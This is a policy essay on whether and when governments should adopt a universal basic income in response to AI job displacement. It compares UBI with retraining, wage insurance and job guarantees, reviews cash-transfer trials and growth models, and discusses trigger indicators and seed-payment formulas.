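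An importing country can still tax what its residents buy, including AI services, whoever sells them. It can also withhold tax on payments to foreign AI companies, if its treaties allow that, or negotiate an agreement to divide the companies' profits by where they make their sales. Such an agreement would need the consent of the countries that benefit most from the present arrangement. Nayebi argues that importing countries' claims to a share of AI revenue have a moral basis, because AI companies depend on data, workers and resources from many countries. He distinguishes the money one country collects, which measures its fiscal capacity, from its fair share.

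### When need and money don't arrive together

Whether AI could pay for a basic income depends on how large the economic gains are and whether the state can tax them. The ability to fund a basic income can vary separately from the need for one, which depends on how many workers AI displaces.

| | Small taxable gains | Large taxable gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Low displacement** | Most people keep their wages. A basic income has to rest on reasons other than AI, and ordinary taxes have to fund it. | Most people keep their wages and the country is richer. The state can afford a dividend, but few people depend on it. |
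| **High displacement** | Many people need an income and the state can't pay for one. | Many people need an income and the state can pay for one. Politics decides whether it does. |

The labour market data so far fit the top left cell. The economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress fall between the cells, with noticeably fewer people in work by 2050 and an economy 25% larger than they would otherwise expect. If growth averaged 2.5% a year before counting that extra 25%, a payment of $12,000 in today's money would cost about 5% of GDP in 2050, which is affordable without a special tax on AI. Altman's 2021 plan and Musk's promises both assume the bottom right cell.

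The bottom left cell is the hard case. A country could end up in it because AI is barely cheaper than the people it replaces, because the profits go abroad, or because companies move when the government tries to tax them. Ford's worry that unemployment will rise before growth does is a temporary version of the same problem. A fully automated economy that kept its profits at home would be unlikely to end up there, since it would have enormous output to share.

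Suppose wages fall from 60% to 40% of GDP while the economy doesn't grow, and the state collects 30% of wages and 10% of capital income. Its revenue would fall from 22% of GDP to 18%. To keep existing services and add a basic income of $12,000 a year, it would need 33% of GDP. With the wage tax unchanged, it would have to raise the rate on capital income from 10% to 35%, which is high but not absurd. If foreigners owned half the capital and paid nothing, the rate on the other half would have to be 70%, and many of its owners would probably leave too. A country that couldn't tax foreign profits could afford only a much smaller payment. Limiting the payment to people without other income would save less than it does today, because there would be many more of them.

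## Whether universal cash is the right response to displacement

A basic income of $12,000 a year pays the same amount to a translator who has lost her job to AI and to her dentist. A government could instead concentrate the money on the translator. It could retrain her, extend her unemployment insurance, or offer wage insurance in case her next job pays less. It could also raise her income to a set minimum or guarantee her a public job.

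The table gives rough yearly costs for the United States if AI displaced 1% (1.7 million people), 10% or 80% of the labour force. It assumes that displaced workers earned $53,000, the American median. Unemployment insurance replaces half of that, and wage insurance covers half the loss for people whose new job pays 30% less. A training course costs $10,000 and the minimum income pays $12,000. The guaranteed job pays $25 an hour, the lowest rate in a resolution that the Democratic congresswoman Ayanna Pressley has reintroduced, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026).

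| Policy | Who it misses | Effect on work | 1.7 million displaced | 17 million | 136 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | People with no vacancy to train for | Raises it if employers are hiring | $17 billion | $170 billion | Little use |
| Wage insurance | Anyone without a new job | Rewards a quick return | $14 billion | Up to $135 billion | Little use |
| Minimum income | People who don't claim | Discourages small jobs | $20 billion | $200 billion | $1.6 trillion |
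| Longer unemployment insurance | New graduates, many freelancers | Lengthens job searches | $45 billion | $450 billion | $3.6 trillion |
| Job guarantee | People unable to work | Keeps people working, but may empty private jobs | $90 billion | $880 billion | $7.1 trillion |
| UBI | Nobody | Somewhat fewer hours | $3.1 trillion | $3.1 trillion | $3.1 trillion |

These are gross costs for displaced people only, except in the last row. They leave out administration and everyone who already needs help today.

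### When AI displaces a few occupations

If AI displaces only a few occupations, a UBI is a very expensive way to help. Its gross cost would be about $1.8 million per displaced worker. Even if the net cost were a sixth of that, about $300,000, each displaced worker would receive only $12,000, less than a quarter of their old salary.

Policies cheaper than universal cash can do more for the people they reach. The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues found in 2022 that programmes training people for a particular industry raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. These programmes screen applicants carefully and work with employers who are hiring, so a national scheme would probably do less well. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that American wage insurance for older workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade got them back into work sooner and paid for itself.

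*The AI Layoff Trap* gives another reason to prefer wage insurance or severance pay to a UBI. In its model, each firm that automates removes wages that workers would have spent at other firms, and it ignores that loss when deciding how much to automate. If displaced workers keep more of their old income, the loss is smaller, and so is the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be good for everyone, whereas a UBI leaves that gap unchanged.

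Existing schemes are small. RAISE US, an initiative partly funded by AI companies, started with more than $500 million (Boak 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). It plans to pilot training in four states and is exploring tax incentives for keeping people in work. If a course cost $10,000, the whole sum would train about 50,000 people.

New graduates, whom AI seems to have affected most so far, are a harder case because they have no previous wage to insure and usually no unemployment insurance. A UBI would reach them, but so would a minimum income or an allowance for first-time jobseekers, at a small fraction of the cost.

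Targeting also requires someone to decide who has lost a job because of AI, and employers' stated reasons are unreliable. Helping everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, would avoid this problem. The Economic Security Project, an American group that campaigns for cash payments, says in *Guaranteed Income* that employers lay off or fire 21 million workers a year. Giving each of them $1,000 a month for six months would cost $126 billion, about 4% of the gross cost of a UBI. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* estimates the cost of a plan for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

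### When unemployment rises and stays high

Suppose unemployment rises by ten percentage points and stays there, which is within the range Amodei warned of in 2025. Retraining and wage insurance would lose much of their value, because both depend on workers finding new jobs. Unemployment insurance runs out after 26 weeks in most American states. A government could extend it indefinitely, but would then pay former lawyers more than former cleaners for years after anyone expected either to return to their old work.

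A guaranteed minimum income would cost about a fifteenth as much as a UBI, before counting the UBI money recovered through tax. Its main drawbacks would still be low take-up and the poverty trap, and mass unemployment could make the trap worse. Sharing out the remaining work in part-time jobs might be useful, but a top-up that falls by a dollar for every dollar earned would discourage people from taking them.

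The job guarantee has the opposite problem. Full-time work at $25 an hour pays $52,000 a year, almost exactly what the median American worker earns. Nearly half of all workers could therefore gain by leaving their jobs for a guaranteed one, unless their employers raised pay to match. The program would then cost far more than the table shows. Higher private pay would also give firms more reason to automate those jobs. A guarantee at a lower wage would avoid much of this.

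A UBI avoids the gaps in the other schemes, since it reaches people who have stopped looking for work and lets everyone keep what they earn. Apart from its cost, the main worry is that people would work less. Researchers have tested this by giving people cash.

### What people did when they received cash

OpenResearch ran the largest recent American trial, which Altman helped to fund. The trial, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), enrolled 3,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 of them, chosen by lottery, received $1,000 a month, while the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Their average annual household income had been about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%. The researchers combined surveys with employers' earnings records and diaries that participants kept on their phones.

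The German trial was much smaller. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compares 107 people who received €1,200 a month with 1,580 who received nothing. All lived alone when the trial began. Finland's 2017–2018 trial is the closest to a test on displaced workers, because everyone in it was unemployed. Kela, the national social insurance agency, picked 2,000 people at random and gave them €560 a month, which they kept if they found work. This was about what they already received in benefits, so the trial tested the effect of removing conditions rather than adding income.

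| | United States | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 on low incomes, aged 21–40 | 107 living alone, aged 21–40 | 2,000 unemployed, aged 25–58 |
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years | €560 a month for two years |
| Employment | Participation 4.1 points lower | No change | No change in the first year, six more days of work in the second |
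| Hours | 1 to 2 fewer a week | Small, uncertain shift to part-time | Not the focus |
| Well-being | Better in the first year only | Better, and still better 18 months later | Better, by recipients' own account |

In the American trial, recipients' own income, not counting the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the comparison group. Partners also worked less, so each dollar received reduced the household's other income by about 28 cents. Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality and could rule out hourly pay gains of more than 58 cents, although supporters of a basic income often hope that it will let people hold out for better jobs. Younger recipients may have studied more, but the overall effect on education was not significant.

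People in the comparison group who were out of work stayed out for 7.8 months on average, and the payments added 0.8 months. Vivalt and colleagues note that extending unemployment insurance has had larger effects. One likely reason is that jobseekers lose unemployment insurance when they take a job but would keep a basic income. For anyone worried that support keeps people out of work, this is a reason to prefer a UBI to longer unemployment insurance.

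*Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann et al., 2025) found that the German recipients were as likely to work as the comparison group and slightly more likely to be in training. The small shift to part-time work would have cost the government about 7.5% of the transfer in lost revenue. The study had only 107 recipients, so it contradicts the American result less clearly than it seems to. If nine in ten people in both groups worked, chance alone could easily move the recipients' employment rate by six points in either direction. Careful matching of the two groups reduces this uncertainty, but a fall of four points would still be hard to detect.

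The Finnish result for the second year is also hard to interpret because the government tightened the rules for ordinary benefit claimants in January 2018, which may have affected the comparison group more than the recipients. The trial does show that removing conditions and letting unemployed people keep their money did not, by itself, get many more of them into work.

Two reviews of the American pilots draw more hopeful conclusions. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, with more than 40,000 recipients. They found that the share of recipients in work rose by 0.8 percentage points on average in the 30 pilots that assigned people at random and published employment results. But only four of these had 500 or more recipients, and small trials produce both gains and losses by chance. The three-year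 OpenResearch trial is better evidence than most of the others because it was large, long and generous.

The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reports that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes it covers. But some of these programmes had no randomly chosen comparison group, and many people who enter a programme without a job would have found one anyway, particularly as the economy recovered from the pandemic. In the better trials, cash reduced work slightly or had no measurable effect.

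### Trials for workers who lost jobs to AI

The AI Dividend, the first cash programme specifically for people harmed by AI, began paying 25 to 50 workers $1,000 a month in March 2026. Its initial funding was $300,000, according to an article shared by BIEN (2026), which is enough to pay 25 people for a year. BIEN added that the scheme doesn't meet its definition of a basic income, since only selected workers receive the money. The scheme also includes retraining, according to Moneywise, so even a larger version could not show the effect of cash alone.

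Pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area, with funding from Google, gave people roughly $1,300 a month for a year. The journalist Eli Tan, who followed some recipients for *The New York Times*, described one of them in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). She was supporting a toddler while attending community college, and the money helped her take in her mother and sister after her grandfather died. Tan thought the biggest benefits were small things that don't appear in economic data, such as a child's first birthday party at an amusement park. His account shows why recipients value cash, but it contains no employment results, and the people he describes had not lost their jobs to AI.

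### Why the findings may not carry over

The trials lasted two or three years, so recipients had good reason to keep jobs they would need when the payments ended. But a temporary payment can also lead people to work less, because it gives them a rare opportunity to take time off. In the American trial, the fall in earnings grew over the three years, which suggests that a permanent payment would reduce work more.

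Jobs were also available during the American trial, which ran from November 2020 to October 2023, and pay for low-income workers was rising quickly for much of that time. The economy loses a recipient's output if they leave a job when employers are short of staff, but not if ten people have applied for the job and one of them takes it. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected a basic income to take about 5.5 million people out of the labour force. If 17 million more people were looking for work, those departures could reduce that number by nearly a third with little loss of output.

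When unemployment is high, a fall in hours does little harm only if the people who leave can be replaced. AI may displace analysts long before it can displace nurses, and a UBI would give both the same reason to work less. A country could then have too many analysts and too few nurses, and a fall in nurses' hours would worsen the shortage.

The trials also did not test the taxes needed to fund a UBI. Recipients of the American payments paid no tax on them because they counted as gifts. About 140,000 private donors funded the German payments, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. Under a real UBI, most people would pay higher taxes, which would reduce the reward for working and add to the payment's own effect on work. A tax on AI profits would avoid some of this added effect, if the state could collect it.

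Finally, a few hundred recipients can't change local wages, rents or attitudes to work. Alaska's dividend is better evidence because the state has paid it to nearly all residents since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it had no effect on overall employment and increased part-time work. Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* suggests that residents' spending creates jobs that offset any fall in the number of people who want to work. But Alaska funds the dividend from oil, and the 2019 payment was $1,606, less than the American trial paid in two months.

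### What a permanent basic income might do over generations

No trial can show how a permanent UBI would affect people who grow up with it. Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income*, estimate this with a model economy. Its simulated people decide whether to go to college, how much to work and save, and how much time and money to spend on their child's skills. They also risk being out of work for years. The model's government gives every adult $8,000 a year and raises taxes on wages to pay for it.

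In the published results, the average tax on an extra dollar of earnings roughly doubles, from about a third to two-thirds. Adults alive when the policy starts are worse off on average, equivalent to losing 5.9% of their consumption. For people born once the economy has fully adjusted, the equivalent loss is 21.9%.

In an earlier version of the paper, where each household received $11,000, Daruich and Fernández show where the losses come from by adding the consequences of the policy one at a time.

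| Version of the policy | Money parents invest in children | College graduates | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation gets it, nobody pays for it | +22% | +7% | +19% |
| Every generation gets it, nobody pays for it | −18% | −26% | +24% |
| Every generation gets it, wage taxes pay for it | −50% | −31% | −12% |
| The same, after wages and interest rates adjust | −50% | −12% | −9% |

In the first row, which resembles a trial, parents receive a one-off gift and spend some of it on their children. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents in the OpenResearch trial also spent more on their children. In the second row, parents know that the state will support their children too, so they invest less in them. The taxes then make skills less rewarding. A permanent policy could therefore reduce spending on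 children even if a trial increases it.

Some of the model's results changed between versions of the paper, however. In the earlier version, adults alive at the start gained 1% on average, and Daruich and Fernández concluded that a UBI might be a useful transitional policy for people whose skills AI or robots had made obsolete. In the published version those adults lose, though the long-run effect has the same direction in both.

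Daruich and Fernández model automation as a higher risk of falling out of work. In the published version, they raise the share of current jobs destroyed over 24 years from 0.5% to 15%. A UBI then becomes slightly less bad for existing adults, whose loss falls from 5.9% to 5.7%, because it insures them against a risk they hadn't prepared for. It becomes much worse for future generations, whose loss rises from 21.9% to 30.7%, because fewer people work and those who do have to pay higher taxes.

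This is a serious argument against introducing a UBI funded by wage taxes when jobs are disappearing. It applies much less to advanced AI. Daruich and Fernández acknowledge that they did not design their model to understand automation. They raise productivity only enough to offset the initial loss of workers, so AI creates no large new income to tax. Capital's share of output is also fixed at a third. The model therefore describes a country with so-so automation, which needs a basic income but can't easily afford one.

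The effects of a UBI also depend on the tax that pays for it. If a consumption tax 38 points higher pays for the UBI, existing adults gain 1.6% and future generations 7.2%. If the same increase pays for a cut in wage taxes instead, they gain 2.8% and 14.4%, so most people in the model would do better with the tax change alone. Luduvice (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs*, also finds that paying $1,000 a month through a consumption tax lowers output and employment, while a smaller UBI that costs no more than the welfare programmes it replaces raises both.

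In *Well-designed UBI can make automation welfare-improving for all US workers*, Benzell and Ye reach a more favourable conclusion than Daruich and Fernández, partly because they make a different comparison. They compare a world with automation and a UBI to one with neither, and find that every age and skill group in the United States can be better off. Daruich and Fernández compare the same risky economy with and without a UBI. Even if a UBI can share the gains from automation, another policy might share them better. Daruich told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he favours early childhood education and targeted cash.

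### When most paid work ends

If four-fifths of the labour force has no paid work, the case against universal cash is much weaker. It would matter little if the payments led people to work less, because their work would add little to output. The other policies would not help much either, because retraining and wage insurance depend on people finding new jobs, and unemployment insurance depends on recent employment. A guaranteed job at $25 an hour would cost more than twice as much as the $12,000 UBI, and the state would be paying for work that machines do better.

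By then, a guaranteed minimum income would be almost identical to a UBI, as in the village, but officials would still have to check everybody's income to withhold money from a few. Critics of a basic income often accept this. *UBI Needs AGI to Make Sense*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, states the condition in its title. AGI is AI that can do any mental work a person can.

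At this point the main alternative to a UBI is universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues judge that either could lastingly reduce inequality under full automation, as long as the UBI is funded by taxes on capital and grows with capital income. Under either policy, people who will never have a job would need much more than $12,000 a year.

Even in this extreme case, Nicholson's objection about prices would apply if housing or personal care remained scarce. Building homes or providing care directly might then help people more than a larger payment. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* models the years before full automation and finds that workers do slightly better if the government lowers both capital taxes and transfers during the transition, because investment raises their wages. But workers gain only 0.7%, compared with 21.6% for business owners, so a government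 that cared about inequality would have little reason to make these cuts.

### What cash does not replace

Bohmann and colleagues cite the psychologist Marie Jahoda, who argued that besides pay, employment gives people a structure to their day, contact with others, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. If she is right, a UBI could prevent poverty in a country without jobs and still leave many people unhappy. Weinzierl's preference for subsidised work rests on a similar concern.

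The German trial offers some reassurance. Recipients reported a stronger sense of purpose, better mental health and greater satisfaction with their lives. The gain in mental health would move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 62nd percentile. Recipients also spent more time with friends, slept longer and gave away 7% to 8% of the money. But they kept their jobs, and Bohmann and colleagues think this probably contributed to the benefits. The trial shows that cash doesn't take the meaning out of life for people who work, but not that it can supply meaning to people who can't find work.

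The American trial is less encouraging, since the gains in well-being disappeared after a year. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the money had less effect there because each payment supported a household of three on average, and because Americans have a weaker safety net. *New Research*, a page of abstracts by one of the trial's researchers, reports some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

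Direct evidence on jobs as a source of meaning comes from the Austrian village of Marienthal, where Jahoda studied mass unemployment in the 1930s. In 2020 the regional employment service began offering a guaranteed job to every long-term unemployed resident. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants gained social contact, daily structure and a sense of common purpose, as well as income and security. The trial was small, and the jobs, such as gardening and renovation, were useful. A guaranteed job might not provide the same purpose if everyone knew that a robot could do it better.

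Supporters of a UBI have a strong reply, which is that AI would cause the job losses, not the cash. The fair comparison is between being unemployed with an income and being unemployed without one. The Finnish recipients, who were unemployed at the start, reported being more satisfied with their lives than ordinary claimants did, though only a minority of each group answered that survey, so the finding is weak. A government could also fund clubs, volunteering or public jobs for people who want them. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on a UBI alone, but it is a weak argument for withholding one from people who have no other income.

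The objection about bargaining power is harder to answer. Van Parijs and Vanderborght expect a basic income to strengthen workers by letting them refuse bad jobs. Bernhard and colleagues show that, in theory, a guaranteed income could shift the gains from a job to either the worker or the employer, and that those gains could take the form of higher pay or better conditions. The American trial found neither better pay nor better conditions. But an employer has no reason to improve a job because one applicant in a thousand receives a payment. Employers might behave differently if every applicant could afford to refuse, and no trial has tested that.

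Refusing a job gives people power only if somebody wants them to do it. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that the safety net brings workers together instead of paying them separately. Like the stronger unions that Liu wants, this would help most while firms still need workers.

Like Acemoglu, Mureithi (2026) warns in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that a basic income could become a way to buy people's acceptance. Supporters can answer that pensioners can't strike either, yet governments in most rich countries still protect their pensions because pensioners vote. But most pensioners feel they have earned their pensions through decades of contributions, and the workers who pay for those pensions expect to receive one in turn. People who had never had a job couldn't make that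 argument when defending their income against owners of capital who didn't expect to need it themselves.

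## Deciding on a basic income before AI's course is known

A universal basic income is hard to justify if AI displaces only a few occupations, but hard to avoid if most paid work ends. Governments have to make policy without knowing which will happen. They could introduce a basic income that turns out to be unnecessary, or have none when millions of people have lost their wages.

### A break-even calculation

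Let L be what society loses by having a UBI it doesn't need, H what it loses by lacking one during mass displacement, and p the probability of mass displacement. The expected loss is (1 − p)L from adopting early and pH from not doing so. Adopting early is therefore better when

p > L ÷ (L + H)

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance on average. If mass displacement were equally likely, H would have to be more than about six times L. The 14% may be too high, since the same economists expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 even after rapid progress. But it covers AI only up to 2030, and displacement could come later, so it may also be too low. In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, written evidence to the US Senate, Korinek (2023) gave at least a 10% chance to AI doing all cognitive work within five years, and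 at least another 10% to AI matching people at all work in about 20 years. If the chance of mass displacement were the combined 20%, H would have to be more than only four times L.

H is easy to overstate because it includes only the harm that an early UBI would have prevented. That harm would be small if the government could start payments within months. It would also be small if AI were still far below Nayebi's funding threshold and no other tax could fill the gap, because the state would have to cut the UBI just as people came to depend on it.

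Suppose, for illustration, that a UBI of $1,000 a month costs society a tenth of the money it moves, because people work less and taxes distort their choices. Ten years of an unneeded UBI would then cost $3.1 trillion. If there is a 14% chance that a UBI will be needed, starting early is justified only if H, the harm from not having one in time, exceeds $19 trillion. That is what 136 million displaced people would lose by going without the payment for nearly twelve years. If a dollar is worth three times as much to someone with no income, the break-even delay falls to about four years.

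If the government paid everyone $10 a month, mainly to have a working system it could expand, the program would cost $31 billion over ten years on the same assumptions, plus the cost of building the system. It would break even if it got $1,000 a month to 17 million displaced people about eleven months sooner.

Much of the disagreement about a UBI is about L, the loss from adopting one that AI turns out not to make necessary. People who value a UBI for reducing poverty or increasing freedom may think L is negative, and if so they should want one whatever AI does. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, argue that if someone leaves a job because of a UBI, society loses nothing, since the job was evidently not worth that person's time. They accept that raising taxes to fund a UBI does cause losses, which could be large. They calculate that $1,000 a month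 for every American would have used almost all federal revenue in 2022. L is also larger if a UBI is difficult to abolish, which seems likely when every voter receives it.

The harm from delaying a basic income depends on how long people could manage without help. Korinek and Juelfs put the median American family's net worth at about two years of income, and less for disadvantaged groups. Much of that is home equity, which people can't easily spend, so many families could get through a delay of a few months but not one of several years.

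The formula also treats the choice as final, but a government can reconsider every year. If the chance that mass displacement will begin in the next year is 1%, the harm from starting late would have to be more than 99 times the cost of one unneeded year of payments to justify starting now. This favours waiting, if governments notice displacement early and can respond quickly.

### Reasons to act early, and reasons to wait

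Governments often can't respond quickly. Many American states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that couldn't handle the surge in claims during the pandemic. Anthropic (2026) notes that the states took months to carry out emergency extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments. Korinek argues on similar grounds for building a universal payment system now.

The pandemic also provides a counterexample, since the federal government began depositing one-off payments within about three weeks of Congress approving them in March 2020. It already had bank details for many people who filed tax returns. Those who earned too little to file, whom a basic income would most need to reach, often waited longer. The slowness of institutions is therefore a good reason to build a complete register and a reliable way to pay people, but it doesn't require large payments yet.

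Korinek and Juelfs also make an argument based on insurance. Nobody can buy insurance against machines making their work worthless, so only the state can provide that protection. People usually have to buy insurance before they know who will suffer the loss, but a state, unlike a private insurer, can collect the money afterwards. Korinek and Juelfs think it could tax the winners' unexpected gains without much economic damage. However, the state might no longer choose to do so once the winners are known.

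Industrialisation brought workers together in cities and spread literacy, which made it easier for them to strike and demand the vote. Trammell and Ho describe how the pressure that sustained democracy and the welfare state could disappear if employers no longer need workers, but they say this view may be too fatalistic. They note that rich countries support pensioners and disabled people, and that wealthy taxpayers hold one another to the rules, because when one cheats, the others' taxes pay for the courts that make him comply.

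Even if the fear that citizens will lose their influence is justified, it supports an early UBI less than advocates suppose, because a future legislature could repeal the UBI once they had. Early adoption would help if it created habits and expectations that later politicians found hard to break, as public pensions have, but that is uncertain. The fear is a better argument for giving people property, which a government would find harder to take back.

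Supporters of waiting point to the cost of a basic income and to what governments could learn in the meantime. Korinek and Juelfs agree that existing programmes are better at reaching people in need today. But cheaper programmes can prepare people poorly for a different future. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a permanent one worse by tying income more closely to having a job. Tax credits for firms that keep their staff seem a likely example.

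Governments could learn more about particular policies from trials, and Anthropic has committed $200 million to fund them, according to the announcement published with Amodei's essay. No trial can reproduce mass displacement, though, and there may be little sign of it in the labour market beforehand. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise until shortly before they collapse. Waiting to decide is most useful for someone who expects displacement to spread gradually from one occupation to the next.

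### What the economists' statement asks for

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement on AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names the organisers as Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Cunningham and the Toronto economist Ajay Agrawal. Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed it, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

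The signatories think AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They say it could cause large-scale job displacement as well as big gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. The full text, printed in *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026), does not mention a basic income. Acemoglu, a critic of UBI, signed it, so a signature does not imply support for one.

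The economics writer Noah Smith explains on Noahpinion that he refused to sign because the text names no policy, and he worried that the organisers might later publish specific proposals that people would associate with him. Geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* objects to steering AI in advance and proposes that governments instead build the ability to respond quickly to whatever problems AI brings. Both this proposal and the original statement are compatible with preparing a payment system before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

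Steering AI development can't wait for certainty in the way a decision on basic income can. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explain that taxes on robots or computing power could push companies towards tools that make workers more productive. These taxes stop working once AI has severely reduced the value of labour, because there is little labour left for the tools to complement. Successful steering makes that outcome less likely, which a UBI probably would not do.

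### Anthropic's three levels of response

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) ties American policy to how severely AI disrupts the economy, measured mainly by unemployment. At any level of disruption, Anthropic wants better statistics, a government unit to track AI's effects, and benefit systems that can expand quickly.

| Unemployment | Main measure | Other measures | Basic income |
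|---|---|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts, eventually for all working-age adults | Wage insurance, training grants, easier licensing, tax credits for keeping staff | No |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, starting automatically in every state | Monthly payments for people whose insurance has run out and for new entrants who can't find work | No |
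| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support with benefits moving towards a common floor | New taxes, and more public spending on work such as care and teaching | One of several candidates |

Unemployment was 4.3% when Anthropic published the document, according to Fortune (2026), and has since fallen to 4.1%, so the country is still below the first level. Anthropic bases its recommendations on AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, and says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for the third level. It also lists public wealth funds and shares for workers as candidates for that level, so it wants to study a basic income but hasn't committed to one.

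There is a wide gap between the second and third levels. Gizmodo's *What happens if AI causes 25% unemployment* presumes that "unprecedented" means unemployment above 25%, roughly the peak of the Great Depression. Amodei warned in 2025 of 10% to 20%, which would fall short of that. The second level's monthly payments partly fill the gap. They would go to graduates and the long-term unemployed, and resemble a guaranteed minimum income that requires recipients to have looked for work.

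Using unemployment as the main measure is a bigger weakness. If most displaced people stopped looking for work, as the forecasts in Karger and colleagues' survey imply, millions could leave the labour force while the country stayed near Anthropic's first level. Anthropic says governments should also watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, but gives no thresholds for them.

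### A payment that grows as the labour share falls

A government could introduce a small UBI before a crisis, with a formula that increases it if AI takes over much human work. Korinek calls this a "seed UBI". The government could also use the system after natural disasters or in a recession.

Korinek and Juelfs suggest linking the payment to the growth of national income that doesn't come from work. This income rises both when the economy grows and when the labour share falls. Even with this link, a payment that starts very small would stay small. The table starts from an assumed labour share of 60% and uses today's prices and population.

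| Monthly payment per adult | Now | Labour share 50%, economy 25% larger | Labour share 20%, economy twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10, growing with non-labour income | $10 | $16 | $40 |
| $100, growing with non-labour income | $100 | $156 | $400 |
| $10, plus a quarter of any non-labour income above 40% of GDP | $10 | About $290 | About $1,830 |

Even in the last column, where the labour share has fallen by two-thirds, the $10 payment has grown only to $40. To replace lost wages, the payment would have to start much higher or follow a formula like the one in the bottom row, which keeps spending low until the labour share falls and then raises it sharply. That formula would cost about 10% of GDP in the last column, so the state would still have to collect a quarter of the additional capital income, which is difficult when owners can move abroad.

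A payment linked to the labour share would grow before most workers were in trouble, because the share can fall a long way while wages are still rising, as in the worked example on automation. This is good preparation, but people who are getting raises would receive the payment too. In the model in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, automation always lowers the labour share in the long run and ordinary technical progress does not, which supports using the share as the indicator. But the share has been falling since about 2000, so the payment would also respond to causes other than AI.

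A basic income tied to non-labour income would work badly in countries that import AI. If a firm replaces a $40,000 employee with a foreign AI service that costs $38,000, domestic wages fall by $40,000 and domestic profits rise by only $2,000. Non-labour income would hardly grow, so the payment would hardly grow either.

Korinek has worked on most of the proposals for payments that adapt and helped to organise the economists' statement. He is on leave at Anthropic, which also cites his research. The agreement between these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

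### Shares as insurance

Korinek and Lockwood suggest a different hedge: giving the public shares in companies, through a sovereign wealth fund or universal basic capital, before anyone knows how profitable AI will be. If AI stalls, the shares earn modest returns. If it transforms the economy, they should earn much more while revenue from wage taxes falls. Nobody has to forecast AI's progress or decide when the emergency has begun. Public ownership of shares also doesn't discourage investment the way a continuing tax on the returns to capital would.

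Many people now have no such protection. According to Korinek and Juelfs, 47% of American families had no money in the stock market in 2019, even indirectly.

Investment accounts have to start early to offer much protection because they grow slowly. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $2,000 after ten years and $7,600 after thirty. Anthropic wants to begin its accounts before disruption is visible, but acknowledges that they could not make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

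Universal basic capital would also be a very expensive hedge if it had to provide enough to live on. If people could withdraw 4% a year, an income of $12,000 would require $300,000 for each adult, or about $77 trillion in total. With Nayebi's ratio of capital to output, that is more than four-fifths of all the capital in the United States. Universal basic capital could therefore replace a UBI only if AI made capital far more valuable or the state transferred most capital to the public. A smaller stake would supplement wages or benefits.

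The choice of investments also matters. The existing American accounts for children can hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants to allow shares in AI companies. Those shares would do well if a few AI companies kept large profits. If competition drove down the price of AI, the firms that use it might keep more of the gains, and a broad fund would be better insurance. Neither investment would help much if the gains went to companies not listed on a stock exchange.

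People could also sell their shares when money was short and have nothing left when they needed it later. Trammell and Ho note that a government could forbid such sales, or give people cash and let them buy shares if they wished. They see an argument for providing shares directly if concentrated ownership would threaten everyone's political freedom, since people have little reason to consider that danger when deciding how much to save.

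### Choosing a trigger

Seed payments and emergency benefits need a rule for when to expand. Any indicator that governments might use has drawbacks.

| Indicator | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Familiar and published monthly | Misses people who stop looking for work |
| Employment of people aged 25 to 54 | Includes those who have stopped looking and is little affected by retirement | Misses new graduates and falling pay |
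| Labour share | Can fall before wages do | Slow to measure, and has many causes |
| Jobs in occupations exposed to AI | Could show displacement early | Depends on how one measures exposure |
| Layoffs that firms blame on AI | Refers directly to AI | Firms choose the reason they give |

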